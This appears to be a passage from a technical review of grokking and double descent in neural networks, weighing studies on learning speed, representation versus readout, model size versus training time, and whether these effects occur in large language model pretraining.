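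The depth of the fall can also be adjusted by changing how often the overfitting pattern is right on new cases. If it were right on half of them instead of none, test accuracy in the double descent example would fall only to 0.70.

The model does not include label noise, although noise strongly affects epoch-wise double descent. To match the noise thresholds that Stephenson and Lee found, one would have to choose different pattern parameters for each noise level. The linear models of learning speed are more informative about noise, because their formulas include it and predict how much harm it does.

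A related problem is that the model uses the same probabilities for training and test cases but applies the numbers gᵢ only to test cases. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that this makes no literal sense when both sets come from the same source, because a network's answer depends only on the input and the weights. They include the distinction to represent networks that overfit, and suggest thinking of each pattern as responsible for a set of inputs, with gᵢ as the share of those inputs it gets right.

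This can be misleading when some training labels are wrong. If 10% of them are wrong, a perfect general rule fits only 90% of the training labels but still classifies every correctly labeled test image correctly. The model, however, would apply the rule to only 90% of test cases and use the other patterns for the rest.

Treating patterns as independent may also be wrong. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe research suggesting that transformers trained on text first learn a core of simple heuristics and later generalise by combining them. If so, the general pattern would consist partly of the heuristics and could not develop separately from them.

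Finally, the model describes accuracy but not loss, so it cannot explain the large rise in test loss in the division experiment. That rise is the feature of the run that most resembles double descent.

Bertolotti and Cazzola call it a "toy statistical model". They note that explanations based on learning speed have the advantage of needing no complicated mechanism, but caution that evidence from linear models may not carry over to deep networks. They conclude that no single mechanism fully explains grokking and that several may act at different stages of training.

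Experiments that change learning speeds provide better evidence than the fit of the curves. Davies and colleagues cite a study in which a simple network grokked sooner when its embedding, the layer that turns each symbol into a list of numbers, had a larger learning rate than the layers after it. They compare this to Heckel and Yilmaz's experiments, which removed epoch-wise double descent by slowing the later layers. Both changes sped up the earlier layers relative to the later ones, which suggests that the relevant speeds may be those of parts of the network rather than of abstract patterns.

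### Measuring representation and readout separately

*Two Speeds of Learning*, a preprint from May 2026, examines this possibility by dividing a network into a representation and a readout. The representation is the list of numbers the network computes for an input just before its last linear layer. The readout is that last layer, which converts the representation into a score for each answer. The paper proposes that in grokking, the readout adapts quickly to the training data while the representation improves more slowly.

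It tracks the two parts with several measures. One is the critical dimension, which is low if the classes stay separate under random projection. This is different from the accuracy of the best possible readout. For example, suppose two classes form clouds in a plane, with centres 4 units apart along one axis, and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 along that axis. The best dividing line classifies about 98% of points correctly, however far the clouds extend along the second axis. But if we project the points onto a line at 45 degrees to the first axis, accuracy depends on the spread along the second. It stays at about 98% if the standard deviation there is 0.1, but drops to about 58% if it is 10.

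A low critical dimension thus means that many different readouts would work. The researchers estimated this dimension for pairs of classes, using 30 examples from each class.

The second measure is the accuracy of a linear probe, which here is a new readout trained with strong weight decay. If the probe is much more accurate than the network, the network's readout is using the representation poorly.

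The third measure, alignment, is high when examples with the same label have similar representations and examples with different labels do not. Under simplified conditions, it indicates how quickly the loss would start to fall if a new readout were trained from zero. The researchers calculated it separately for training and test data, and they interpret a higher value on training data as a sign that the readout is learning in a direction that favours those examples.

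### Changes before grokking

The researchers trained fully connected networks and transformers on three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and sparse parity with three relevant bits out of 40. They repeated each of the six combinations of network and task three times. In most cases, they considered grokking to have started when test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum.

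In all six combinations, part of the drop in critical dimension came before grokking began. This early part was roughly 20 to 80% of the total drop on training data and 5 to 50% on test data. A strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay fixed until grokking starts, would predict almost no early drop.

These percentages include the time when the networks were still memorising, so not all of the early improvement happened during the plateau in test accuracy. The range is also wide. At 5%, nearly all the improvement on new data would have come after grokking began, while 50% suggests a much more gradual process. One of the six combinations is less reliable, because the transformer learning sparse parity clearly grokked in only one of its three runs.

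Alignment was higher on training data than on test data throughout the delay. The gap was usually largest after training accuracy became nearly perfect and before grokking began, and it shrank as the network generalised. Comparison networks that did not grok had much smaller gaps.

It is less clear that this difference comes from the readout, because the alignment measure uses only the representations and the labels, not the readout's weights. A higher value on training data means that the representation sorts training examples by label better than it sorts test examples, so the representation itself may have overfitted. The result is consistent with a readout that learns too fast, but it doesn't separate the readout from the representation as clearly as the paper's terms suggest.

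The comparison networks were also set up differently from the networks that grokked. For the fully connected network learning permutations, the comparison network trained on 75% of the table instead of 42%, and its readout's starting weights were 100 times smaller. More training data could by itself reduce the difference between training and test examples.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the representation improves gradually. The researchers varied the output scale of a transformer learning modular addition. When the scale was large enough to cause grokking, training and test accuracy no longer changed together. But changes in the representation measures stayed closely correlated between training and test data at every scale. The representation can therefore improve on both kinds of data while accuracy improves on only one.

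Networks that grokked also learned representations that were useful for a related task. The researchers froze networks trained on addition and fitted a new readout to predict differences instead of sums. Late in training, the readout worked better on new examples for networks that had grokked than for those in the comparison group. The researchers got a similar result with permutations, though they describe both findings as preliminary.

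Even so, the average representations of different classes came to point in more similar directions in the fully connected networks and in less similar directions in the transformers. Both kinds of network produced the usual grokking curve, so the same curve can come from different internal changes.

### When the representation gets worse

*Two Speeds of Learning* classifies Liu and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment as spurious grokking, because the representation gets worse before test accuracy improves. Producing grokking in that experiment required multiplying the starting weights by more than four and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The paper's version multiplied the weights by six and trained a network with two hidden layers for 200,000 epochs.

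During this time, the linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests the readout had overfitted. The researchers attribute the delay to an unsuitable training setup, not to slow progress towards a general solution.

They also point out that the network reached only about 80% test accuracy, whereas a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, can reach nearly 98% on handwritten digits. This comparison may exaggerate the problem, because the paper does not state that the support vector machine was also limited to 1,000 images.

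The delay and the worsening both disappeared when the researchers used ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images. Because they changed both conditions at once, this experiment can't show which one mattered. Jeffares and colleagues' version of the experiment suggests that the starting weights are the main cause of the long delay.

This diagnosis is compatible with Liu and colleagues' explanation that the weight norm was too large. Large starting weights could damage the representation at first, and weight decay could later undo some of the damage. The late improvement would then be a recovery from that damage, which is not what Davies and colleagues mean by a slow general pattern.

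The paper's double descent experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay. With label noise, the representation again got worse while test accuracy fell. Alignment decreased, and the probe's accuracy on correct labels stopped improving. Both effects were stronger with 20% label noise than with 10%, and without label noise neither they nor double descent appeared.

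During the recovery, alignment with the wrong labels became higher than alignment with the correct ones, which the researchers take as evidence that wrong labels then dominated the readout's learning. The worsening representation helps explain why test accuracy falls, but not why it recovers, since we would expect accuracy to get worse if wrong labels increasingly determine what the readout learns. Something else must limit the damage, perhaps the gradual separation of correctly labeled and mislabeled images that Kubo and colleagues observed.

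The result also fits poorly with the pattern-learning model. If a useful slow pattern were steadily developing during overfitting, the representation should improve, or at least not get worse. The measurements don't show such a pattern, but they don't rule one out, because overfitting could hide its progress by disrupting the representation at the same time.

### A common cause, or real and induced cases?

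Davies and colleagues compare how fast a network learns patterns that generalise well and patterns that do not, whereas *Two Speeds of Learning* compares how fast two parts of a network learn, the representation and the readout. The two accounts fit together for grokking on arithmetic tasks if the readout mainly memorises while the representation slowly acquires the general pattern. In double descent with label noise, the representation is slower than the readout and also moves in the wrong direction for a time.

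The paper presents its framework as an explanation of both phenomena, but its results also suggest dividing them into genuine and spurious cases. This division is hard to base on whether a phenomenon disappears under standard training, because grokking on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity also disappeared when the researchers changed the training setup, yet they count these cases as genuine. They acknowledge that clear examples of both phenomena typically don't arise in ordinary training and researchers induce them deliberately.

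Datasets can have noisy labels even when nobody adds noise. Stephenson and Lee avoided CIFAR-100 because its original labels are much noisier or more ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10. Wrong labels could therefore cause double descent in practice.

A better distinction is whether the representation improves or deteriorates during the delay. By this criterion, grokking on handwritten digits is more like double descent under label noise than like grokking on modular addition. The distinction therefore separates some cases of grokking from others, rather than grokking from double descent, and learning speed alone does not unite the cases on either side.

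This grouping is based on one example of spurious grokking and one double descent setup. It also leaves open whether double descent has a genuine form, in which the representation keeps improving while test error rises. Heckel and Yilmaz's two-layer network would be a good test, because it showed double descent on noiseless data and stopped showing it when they changed the relative speeds at which its layers learned. If its representation improved throughout, that would be much stronger evidence that slow learning of useful patterns can cause both phenomena.

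## Does enlarging a model have the same effect as training it longer?

Davies and colleagues claim that a network's performance changes in much the same way when it gets larger as when it trains for longer. Double descent occurs as either model size or training time increases. If the claim is right, grokking should too. Among networks trained for the same time, some would fit the training data but do badly on new data, and only much larger ones would do well on both. Davies and colleagues call this model-wise grokking.

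This duality between size and time has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the curves for model size and training time only have the same shape. In the strong version, a larger network goes through the same stages as a smaller one, but faster, so extra parameters could replace extra training. Experiments on modular arithmetic support the weak version under some conditions but contradict the strong one.

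### Grokking across model sizes

Davies and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps. They tried many widths, where width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each symbol, and plotted the loss against both width and steps.

Test loss followed the same pattern as either training time or network width increased. As a network of fixed width trained, the loss fell, rose sharply from about the point where the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. The same happened as width increased at a fixed number of steps, provided there were enough steps for the loss to eventually become low. After 400,000 steps, training accuracy was high at widths where test accuracy was still low, and test accuracy caught up only in wider networks. This was the first demonstration of model-wise grokking. Double descent was clear in the loss but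 faint in the accuracy, both across widths and over time in a single run.

The experiment supports the weak version of the duality on one task. It can't establish the strong version, because it compares networks after the same number of training steps. A wider network may do better because it learns faster, or because it reaches a solution that the narrow network never would.

Weight decay probably had little to do with the late improvement. The training algorithm, AdamW, shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay setting was 0.00001, so weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.4% over all 400,000 steps.

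### Four kinds of training behavior

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain the effect of model size differently in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They examine how Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size changes with model size. Above this dataset size, the general rule needs a smaller weight norm than memorising does.

In one experiment, researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, varying the width from 32 to 64 and the number of training examples from 2,000 to 4,000. Wider networks needed less data to generalise. Networks of width 64 reached nearly perfect validation accuracy with 3,000 examples, while those of width 32 needed 4,000.

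They also measured how much each network could memorise by assigning a random answer to each of the 12,769 sums (the same one for a + b and b + a) and counting how many the network learned. Wider networks memorised more.

As width increases, then, memorisation capacity rises and the critical dataset size falls. Huang and colleagues use these two quantities to define four regimes:

- **Progression.** The training set is larger than the memorisation capacity. The network first memorises part of the data, with no benefit on new sums. It then partly learns the rule, which raises both training and validation accuracy. An example is a network of width 8 with 3,000 examples.
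- **Ungrokking.** The network can memorise all the data, but the dataset is below the critical size. The network memorises and never generalises, as at width 32 with 2,600 examples.
- **Semi-grokking.** The network can memorise all the data, and the dataset is close to the critical size. Validation accuracy improves late but only to a middling level, as at width 32 with 3,000 examples.
- **Grokking.** The network can memorise all the data, and the dataset is above the critical size. The network memorises first and generalises later, as at width 64 with 3,000 examples.

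Varma and colleagues use "ungrokking" for a network that loses a rule it has already learned. Huang and colleagues extend the word to networks that never learn the rule, because the same tendency to memorise explains both cases.

Progression and grokking both involve a late improvement, but for different reasons. In progression, the network cannot lower its training loss any further by memorising, so minimising the loss drives it to learn the rule. In grokking, the training loss is already close to zero, and the network shifts to the rule because the rule needs smaller weights. In line with this, the weight norm rose during the improvement at width 8 and fell at width 64. Progression was also less reliable. Networks of width 8 learned the rule at very different speeds in different runs, and some runs did not show the pattern at all.

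### Why accuracy dips at middle sizes

The four regimes explain when double descent should appear as networks get wider. With few training examples, a network becomes large enough to memorise them all while the critical dataset size is still above the number of examples. As width increases, networks therefore pass through progression, ungrokking, semi-grokking and grokking, and validation accuracy rises, falls and rises again. With more examples, the critical dataset size is already below the number of examples by the time a network can memorise them, so networks pass directly from progression to grokking and accuracy only rises.

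Huang and colleagues tested this with widths from 4 to 100, training 11 networks for each combination of width and dataset size:

| Task | Training examples | Validation accuracy as width increases |
|---|---|---|
| a + b modulo 113 | 2,600 | Rises, drops to zero at widths 24 to 40, then partly recovers |
| a + b modulo 113 | 3,000 | Rises, with a dip at widths 28 to 36 |
| a + b modulo 113 | 4,000 or 5,000 | Rises throughout |
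| (a + b)² modulo 113 | 3,000 | Rises, drops to zero at width 24, then recovers |

The last row is a test of the theory. A harder rule to learn should raise the critical dataset size without changing how much a network can memorise, so double descent should become more pronounced. Double descent was indeed more pronounced, with the same number of examples that had produced only a shallow dip for ordinary addition.

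However, changing the task may also have made memorising easier. Squares modulo 113 take only 57 different values, so each answer contains about 5.8 bits instead of 6.8. Networks could therefore have fully memorised the training data at a smaller width, which would also widen the range in which they only memorise.

In this account, double descent is a change from one kind of training behavior to another. In linear regression, by contrast, the peak in test error comes from label noise and is highest when the model can only just fit the data. Here no labels are wrong, and networks trained on 2,600 examples failed over a range of widths even though they had more than enough parameters to fit the data. Extra parameters helped only once they made the rule more efficient than memorising.

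Huang and colleagues do not explain why the critical dataset size falls with width. Redundant parameters could be the reason, but Huang and colleagues did not separately measure the weight norms needed to implement the rule and to memorise the data. They also inferred the regimes from accuracy alone, whereas Nanda and colleagues had identified the rule inside the network.

Davies and colleagues also observed model-wise grokking with the smaller training sets. It disappeared with more data, because networks still in the progression regime could already reach perfect accuracy on both training and validation data. The similarity between the effects of model size and training time in their experiment may therefore depend on how much of the table the networks train on.

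### Which comes first, memorising or generalising?

Huang and colleagues' regimes depend on which solution a network ends up with, whereas Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, look at which solution it reaches first. Their main finding is that a network can have enough capacity to memorise its training data and still generalise without delay. Grokking begins only in larger networks, near the size at which memorising becomes faster than generalising. They presented an earlier version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*.

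They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo p, for ten primes p from 97 to 139, using half of each table. They measured two times, both in epochs:

- The memorisation time is how long a network takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random data. The random dataset contains as much information as the answers in the division task.
- The generalisation time is how long a network of the same size takes to reach 99% validation accuracy on the division task itself.

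Song and Ye count a model size as consistently grokking if all ten networks of that size reach 99% training accuracy on the division task before they reach 98% validation accuracy. The first size at which this happens is the onset of grokking.

Across the ten primes, the onset size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the memorisation and generalisation times were equal, but it was typically about 32% smaller. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the generalisation time and the delay both come from the same validation curves. The memorisation time is more independent because it comes from separate training runs.

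This is a much weaker sense of grokking than in the original experiments. At p = 113, all ten networks with about 138,000 parameters showed a delay, but the shortest lasted only two epochs. Even a network that has learned the rule from the start might easily fit its training examples an epoch or two before it does equally well on new ones. Networks can also differ a lot near the onset. At p = 107, at least one of the ten networks with about 137,000 parameters showed no delay, although these networks had nearly three times the parameters needed to memorise their data.

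### A worked example

For p = 113, the division table has 113 × 112 = 12,656 entries, so a training set of half the table has 6,328 examples. The network can answer with any of 115 symbols (the 113 numbers and two special symbols), so storing one randomly chosen answer takes log₂ 115, or about 6.85, bits. Memorising the training set therefore requires a capacity of about 43,300 bits.

By training networks on random data, Song and Ye estimated that each additional parameter stores about 0.785 bits. By this estimate, about 55,000 parameters are enough. Let f be the share of a network's capacity that the training set takes up, which is 55,000 divided by the number of parameters. Their measurements of the memorisation time, in epochs, approximately follow

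12.07 × exp(11.1f)

A network with 200,000 parameters has f = 0.28 and takes about 260 epochs to memorise the data. One with a million parameters has f = 0.055 and takes about 22 epochs. At 55,000 parameters, where f = 1, the formula gives about 800,000 epochs, so a network that is only just large enough would in practice never finish memorising.

Song and Ye give a possible reason for the exponential. An update that helps with one example can disturb others the network has already stored. If each stored example cancels a small fraction of the update, the progress left from that update shrinks exponentially with the number of examples per parameter. Song and Ye do not claim to have shown that this happens in their transformers.

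In a few separate runs at p = 113, the formula was close for the two larger network sizes but not for the smallest. Two networks with 1.54 million parameters memorised random data in 17 epochs on average (the formula predicts 18), and two with 146,000 parameters took 814 (the formula predicts 800). But two networks with 114,000 parameters needed more than 10,000 epochs, about four times as many as predicted. One likely reason is that the fit left out runs that had not finished within 5,000 epochs, which makes small networks look faster than they are.

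The generalisation time is approximately proportional to 1 divided by the number of parameters to the power 1.11. To compare the two times, Song and Ye fitted the memorisation formula again to a narrower range of f, which gave 2.94 × exp(15.5f). For p = 113, the formulas give these times in epochs:

| Parameters | Memorising (first fit) | Memorising (second fit) | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
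| 150,000 | 720 | 870 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 260 | 210 | 120 |
| 240,000 | 155 | 100 | 100 |
| 400,000 | 56 | 25 | 58 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 7 | 21 |

In the second fit, memorising becomes faster than learning the rule above roughly 240,000 parameters. Below that size, the network learns the rule before it could have memorised the answers, so it has no memorised solution to replace. This boundary is only approximate, since networks with 138,000 parameters already showed short delays.

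### A predicted limit on grokking

The two formulas also predict no consistent grokking at any network size once the prime p exceeds about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). The division table grows roughly with p², so memorising half of it requires larger networks as p increases. Larger networks also generalise faster, but the memorisation time in the second fit cannot fall below 2.94 epochs. The range of sizes in which memorising is faster than generalising therefore narrows as p increases, until no such sizes remain.

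Song and Ye checked this with larger primes. At p = 197 and p = 199, they trained networks with about 100,000 to 10 million parameters. No size produced a delay in all ten networks, and the same was true at p = 193. But five of the sizes they tried at p = 173, 181 and 191 showed consistent grokking, although these primes are also above the predicted limit.

The result at p = 197 depends partly on how strict the criterion is. At one size, eight of the ten networks showed a delay, though of only one or two epochs. A separate study of the same prime, with five networks per size, found a size at which all five showed a delay. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly for six primes from 173 to 197, the times also crossed in every case, contrary to the formulas.

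The predicted limit is also sensitive to the fit. It lies at f = 0.07, while the second fit used only values of f above 0.22. If we combine the first fit with the same formula for generalisation, the limit drops to about p = 117, which is too low, because Song and Ye found consistent grokking at 127, 131, 137 and 139. The experiments therefore support the prediction that consistent grokking becomes rarer as p increases, but not a particular limit.

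A simpler reason for this trend may be that the training set grows with p. Half of the table is 4,656 examples at p = 97 but 19,306 at p = 197, and Power and colleagues had already found that training and test accuracy rise roughly together when data are plentiful. Song and Ye's results support this explanation, because grokking returned at p = 197 when they trained on less of the table. It began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table and at about 110,000 with 25%. Their theory also predicts this, because a smaller training set is quicker to memorise.

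### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree about networks just large enough to memorise their data. Huang and colleagues say that such a network either only memorises or memorises first and generalises later, whereas Song and Ye say that it generalises at once and that delayed generalisation appears only in considerably larger networks.

The amount of data probably explains part of this. Huang and colleagues saw networks that memorised without generalising when they trained on about 20% of the table, while Song and Ye's main experiments used 50%. When Huang and colleagues used 4,000 or 5,000 examples (31 to 39% of the table), they found no such networks either. Some of their small networks also learned both the training and validation data well without first memorising all the training data, which is close to what Song and Ye describe.

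The task is a less likely explanation. Huang and colleagues used addition and Song and Ye mainly used division, but Song and Ye got a similar pattern when they repeated their experiment with addition. The onset of grokking again followed the crossing of the two times across five primes p, though it came at a size about 59% smaller. But in that experiment, the crossing did not predict the onset detectably better than p and the type of task did.

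Regularisation could matter more. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which makes memorising harder by randomly switching off some of a network's internal values during training. When they lowered the weight decay from 1 to 0.3, grokking began about 60% below the crossing. They did not vary the dropout.

Dropout also affected their measurements, because they recorded training accuracy with dropout on but validation accuracy with it off. On random data, measuring training accuracy without dropout would have shortened the memorisation times by a factor of two to fourteen, with the largest difference in narrow networks. Some networks that seemed to generalise at once may therefore have memorised their data slightly earlier than measured.

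The architectures also differ. Huang and colleagues used one layer with four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different symbols, while Song and Ye used two layers with one head. Song and Ye's tests of deeper networks were inconclusive because they could determine both the crossing and the onset in only two of 25 cases. Neither group tried the other's setup. Training Song and Ye's networks on 20% of an addition table, without dropout, would show which difference matters.

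The two theories are compatible. Efficiency determines whether a network uses the rule or the memorised answers after long training, and speed determines which it learns first. Huang and colleagues plot final accuracy against width, so their plot does not show whether a network generalised at once or grokked.

Findings also conflict on whether the delay grows or shrinks with size. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) uses a bottleneck to limit the capacity of networks learning modular arithmetic. As the bottleneck widens, the networks first fail to represent the task, then memorise without generalising, and finally grok with a shrinking delay. In Song and Ye's experiments, by contrast, enlarging a network can create a delay. Both findings could be right at different sizes. In the table for p = 113, the second fit gives a delay of zero at 240,000 parameters,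 about 33 epochs at 400,000 and 14 at a million.

### Where size and time differ

In Song and Ye's measurements, enlarging a network changes how long it takes to generalise relative to how long it takes to memorise, so a larger network does not simply go through the same stages faster. With the second fit, generalising takes a fifth as long as memorising at 150,000 parameters but three times as long at a million, so enlarging the network can reverse the order in which it would reach the two solutions. The first fit gives a smaller change, from about a quarter as long to about equally long.

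A larger network may memorise its training data first and grok later, even when a smaller network generalises at once on the same data. Training the smaller network for longer cannot produce this delay, because that network has already generalised and longer training only continues the same run.

Longer training may also fail where a larger network would succeed. According to Huang and colleagues, a network in the ungrokking regime keeps its memorised answers because they need a smaller weight norm than the rule does. More training does not change this, but more width lowers the critical dataset size and can make the rule the better solution. Similarly, in the earlier example of noisy linear regression, a model with 90 features has a larger error than a model with 200, even when the smaller model is trained indefinitely.

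It is also unclear how much a larger network speeds up generalisation. Doubling a transformer's width roughly quadruples its parameters and, according to Song and Ye's formula, makes it generalise more than four times as fast. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a much smaller effect in fully connected networks with two hidden layers. Among 297 runs that generalised on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97, doubling the width divided the time to generalise by only about 1.2, while doubling the training data divided it by about four.

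Kataria's estimate for width is uncertain because it comes from only three widths. Kataria's networks had between 100,000 and 960,000 parameters, which overlaps with the range that Song and Ye studied, so the difference is probably due to the architecture and training settings rather than size alone.

Beyond a certain point, a larger network may even learn more slowly. Song and Ye found that training and validation both slowed down in their widest transformers at a fixed learning rate. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this could happen. A network needs enough hidden neurons to find all the features the task requires, but having very many neurons can weaken the signal each one learns from.

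There is also more than one way to enlarge a model. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks of different depths on addition modulo 97. Fully connected networks of depth four failed to generalise, while networks of depth eight grokked if they had residual connections, which let information skip layers. Adding layers can therefore prevent generalisation unless the architecture also changes in other ways, whereas training a network for longer leaves its architecture the same.

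Nakkiran and colleagues compared model size and training time using effective model complexity, the number of examples a network can fit. Two networks with the same effective model complexity may still differ in how quickly they learn the underlying rule and in whether training favours it over memorisation.

A stricter test of the duality would continue the experiment of Davies and colleagues until the narrow networks stopped changing. If they eventually reached the same test loss as the wide ones, size would mainly have affected how fast the networks learned. A higher final loss would mean that the wide networks had found solutions that the narrow ones could not reach by training longer.

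## Do the two phenomena occur in large language models?

Most of the experiments so far used small networks that went through their training data many times. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. It usually goes through each text only about once. Such a model never comes close to fitting its training data exactly, so double descent and grokking have little chance to appear in their usual form. Double descent does appear when part of the text is repeated many times. The evidence for grokking in pretraining is much weaker than the evidence for double descent.

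Training loss and test loss also differ little when a model trains in a single pass over its data. Each batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch already measures how well the model predicts unseen text. Grokking requires a gap between training and test performance that closes late in training, and single-pass training produces hardly any gap.

### Why scaling studies show no peak

Scaling studies measure how a model's loss changes with its size and the amount of training data. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a position paper by Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar, double descent is generally absent from the best-known scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, perhaps because regularisation hides the peak. Another possible reason is that these models are far from the interpolation threshold. To check this,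 we need to know how much a language model can memorise.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation with random data. They trained small language models with the GPT-2 architecture on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model can beat guessing only by memorising. The number of bits still needed to write a sequence down with a trained model's help is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to that sequence. If that number is 104, the model has memorised the other 600 bits.

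The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the total number of memorised bits levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity. This capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so a model with a million parameters could store about 5,100 random sequences. Using 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

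These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data. They also depend on the setup, since Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in their transformers trained on random labels.

By a rough calculation, ordinary pretraining is far from this limit. A language model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. To fit its training text exactly, it would have to memorise about that much for every token. If it can memorise 3.6 bits per parameter, it can do this only with fewer than about 1.25 different training tokens per parameter.

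Developers train large language models on far more data than the threshold amount. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is almost 1,900 per parameter. Models trained on this much data are well on the classical side of the threshold, where Nakkiran and colleagues' conjecture also predicts that more parameters will help.

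Whether a peak appears also depends on which training runs a study includes. Kim and colleagues point out that a well-known 2020 scaling study found that the loss rose when models became too large for a fixed amount of text. A 2023 study of repeated text left out most of the runs that overfitted, then fitted a formula in which more epochs always help.

### What happens when the capacity is full

Morris and colleagues then studied real text, which a model can predict well without having memorised it. They therefore compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text, and counted only the bits that the smaller model saved relative to the reference as memorised. If the reference needs 200 bits to encode a sequence and the smaller model needs 150, the smaller model has memorised 50 bits. If the smaller model needs more bits than the reference, it has memorised none.

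As the training set grew, memorisation first increased and then decreased. The loss on new text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity and fell once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues conclude that models memorise until they reach capacity, after which "grokking" begins and general patterns replace memorised details. They suggest that when a model can no longer store each text separately, it has to share information between texts.

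They call the rise and fall in test loss double descent. This fits the original meaning, since Nakkiran and colleagues also found that more data could hurt performance near the threshold. However, the improvement occurs on the opposite side of the threshold from the one that made double descent famous. Here test loss falls because the model has become too small to memorise all the training data, as would be expected from classical statistics.

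Their use of "grokking" departs further from the original. Each point on their curve is a separate model trained on a different amount of text, so the curve shows no delay during training. (Their list of limitations even cites "Deep Double Descent", which came out before the word had this meaning, as the source for grokking.)

The original grokking networks did not run out of capacity either. Even at Song and Ye's lower figure, Power and colleagues' network could have stored the answers to its training equations about ten times over, and it still learned the rule.

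Morris and colleagues describe something closer to the regime that Huang and colleagues call progression, in which a network learns the rule because it cannot memorise any more examples. Running out of capacity may therefore be one reason that networks generalise, but it isn't a requirement, because Song and Ye's smaller networks generalised at once while they still had spare capacity.

### Grokking in separate groups of text

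Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a delay during the training of OLMoE, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any given token. Li and colleagues compared ten versions saved at equal intervals during pretraining, on text and tests from mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

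They counted a piece of training text as memorised from the first version where its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions and gave it standard test questions. A question counted as learned once nearly all later versions answered it correctly.

Li and colleagues found no grokking across the whole model. Different texts reached a stable loss at different times, and test performance also improved at different times. They state that the usual form of grokking, in which the model memorises most of the data together and most test performance jumps later, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

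They therefore looked for "local" grokking. They grouped the training texts by when the model memorised them and the test questions by when the model learned them. They then used a separate language model to measure how similar the groups were in meaning, and matched each group of texts with one group of questions to maximise total similarity. In the four matched pairs they plot for mathematics, test accuracy jumped after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts the model had memorised later.

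Li and colleagues measured the losses and test answers, but they inferred the link between them from similar wording. No experiment removed a group of texts to test whether the model still learned the matching questions. The jumps are partly a result of the grouping, because questions selected for becoming reliably correct at the same time will show a jump at that time. Li and colleagues also concentrated on texts memorised early, which makes it more likely that the model learned the matching questions later.

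"Memorised" is also a misleading word for what Li and colleagues measured. They set the threshold in each area so that 20 to 25% of the texts passed before the end of training. For chemistry, they tested thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0, which correspond to a typical probability of only 14 to 22% for each correct token. A text can even pass before the model has trained on it. They acknowledge this and say that earlier researchers might have called it generalisation. The delay may simply mean that predicting mathematical text moderately well is easier than solving mathematical problems.

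Their measurements inside the model are more informative. For each text, they listed the experts that the model used most in each layer, then counted how many changes were needed to turn one text's list into another's. After the loss had levelled off, the lists for texts from the same area became more alike. The lists for mathematics texts and code texts did not consistently become more alike, so the effect is probably not just a general change in how the model uses its experts.

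The similarity of these lists tracked test accuracy closely, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 for the number of changes, while training and validation loss did not track it consistently. But there were at most ten versions to compare, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. Li and colleagues also prove a limit on test error that is lower when the choice of experts is simpler. The proof assumes that this choice stays fixed during training, so it can't explain why the change they observed would improve accuracy.

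Kubo and colleagues list this study among reports of grokking. The study is evidence that a model keeps reorganising after its loss on some texts has stabilised, which resembles the hidden progress in small networks that grok. However, it does not show that a large model first overfits its data and then generalises.

### Double descent under repeated data

The clearest case of double descent in language models comes from Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, repeating a small part of the data many times and using the rest once. In one setup, 90 billion tokens were new and the other 10 billion were 100 million tokens repeated 100 times. A model with 800 million parameters trained this way did only about as well on new text as a normally trained model half its size.

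Repeating a larger selection fewer times, or a tiny one many more times, did little damage. The damage was greatest when the loss on the repeated text was approaching zero. When 90% of the training tokens came from the repeated selection, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, the test loss had a long plateau instead of a rise. This is epoch-wise double descent without wrong labels, and the threshold is the point at which the model fits only the repeated part of its data.

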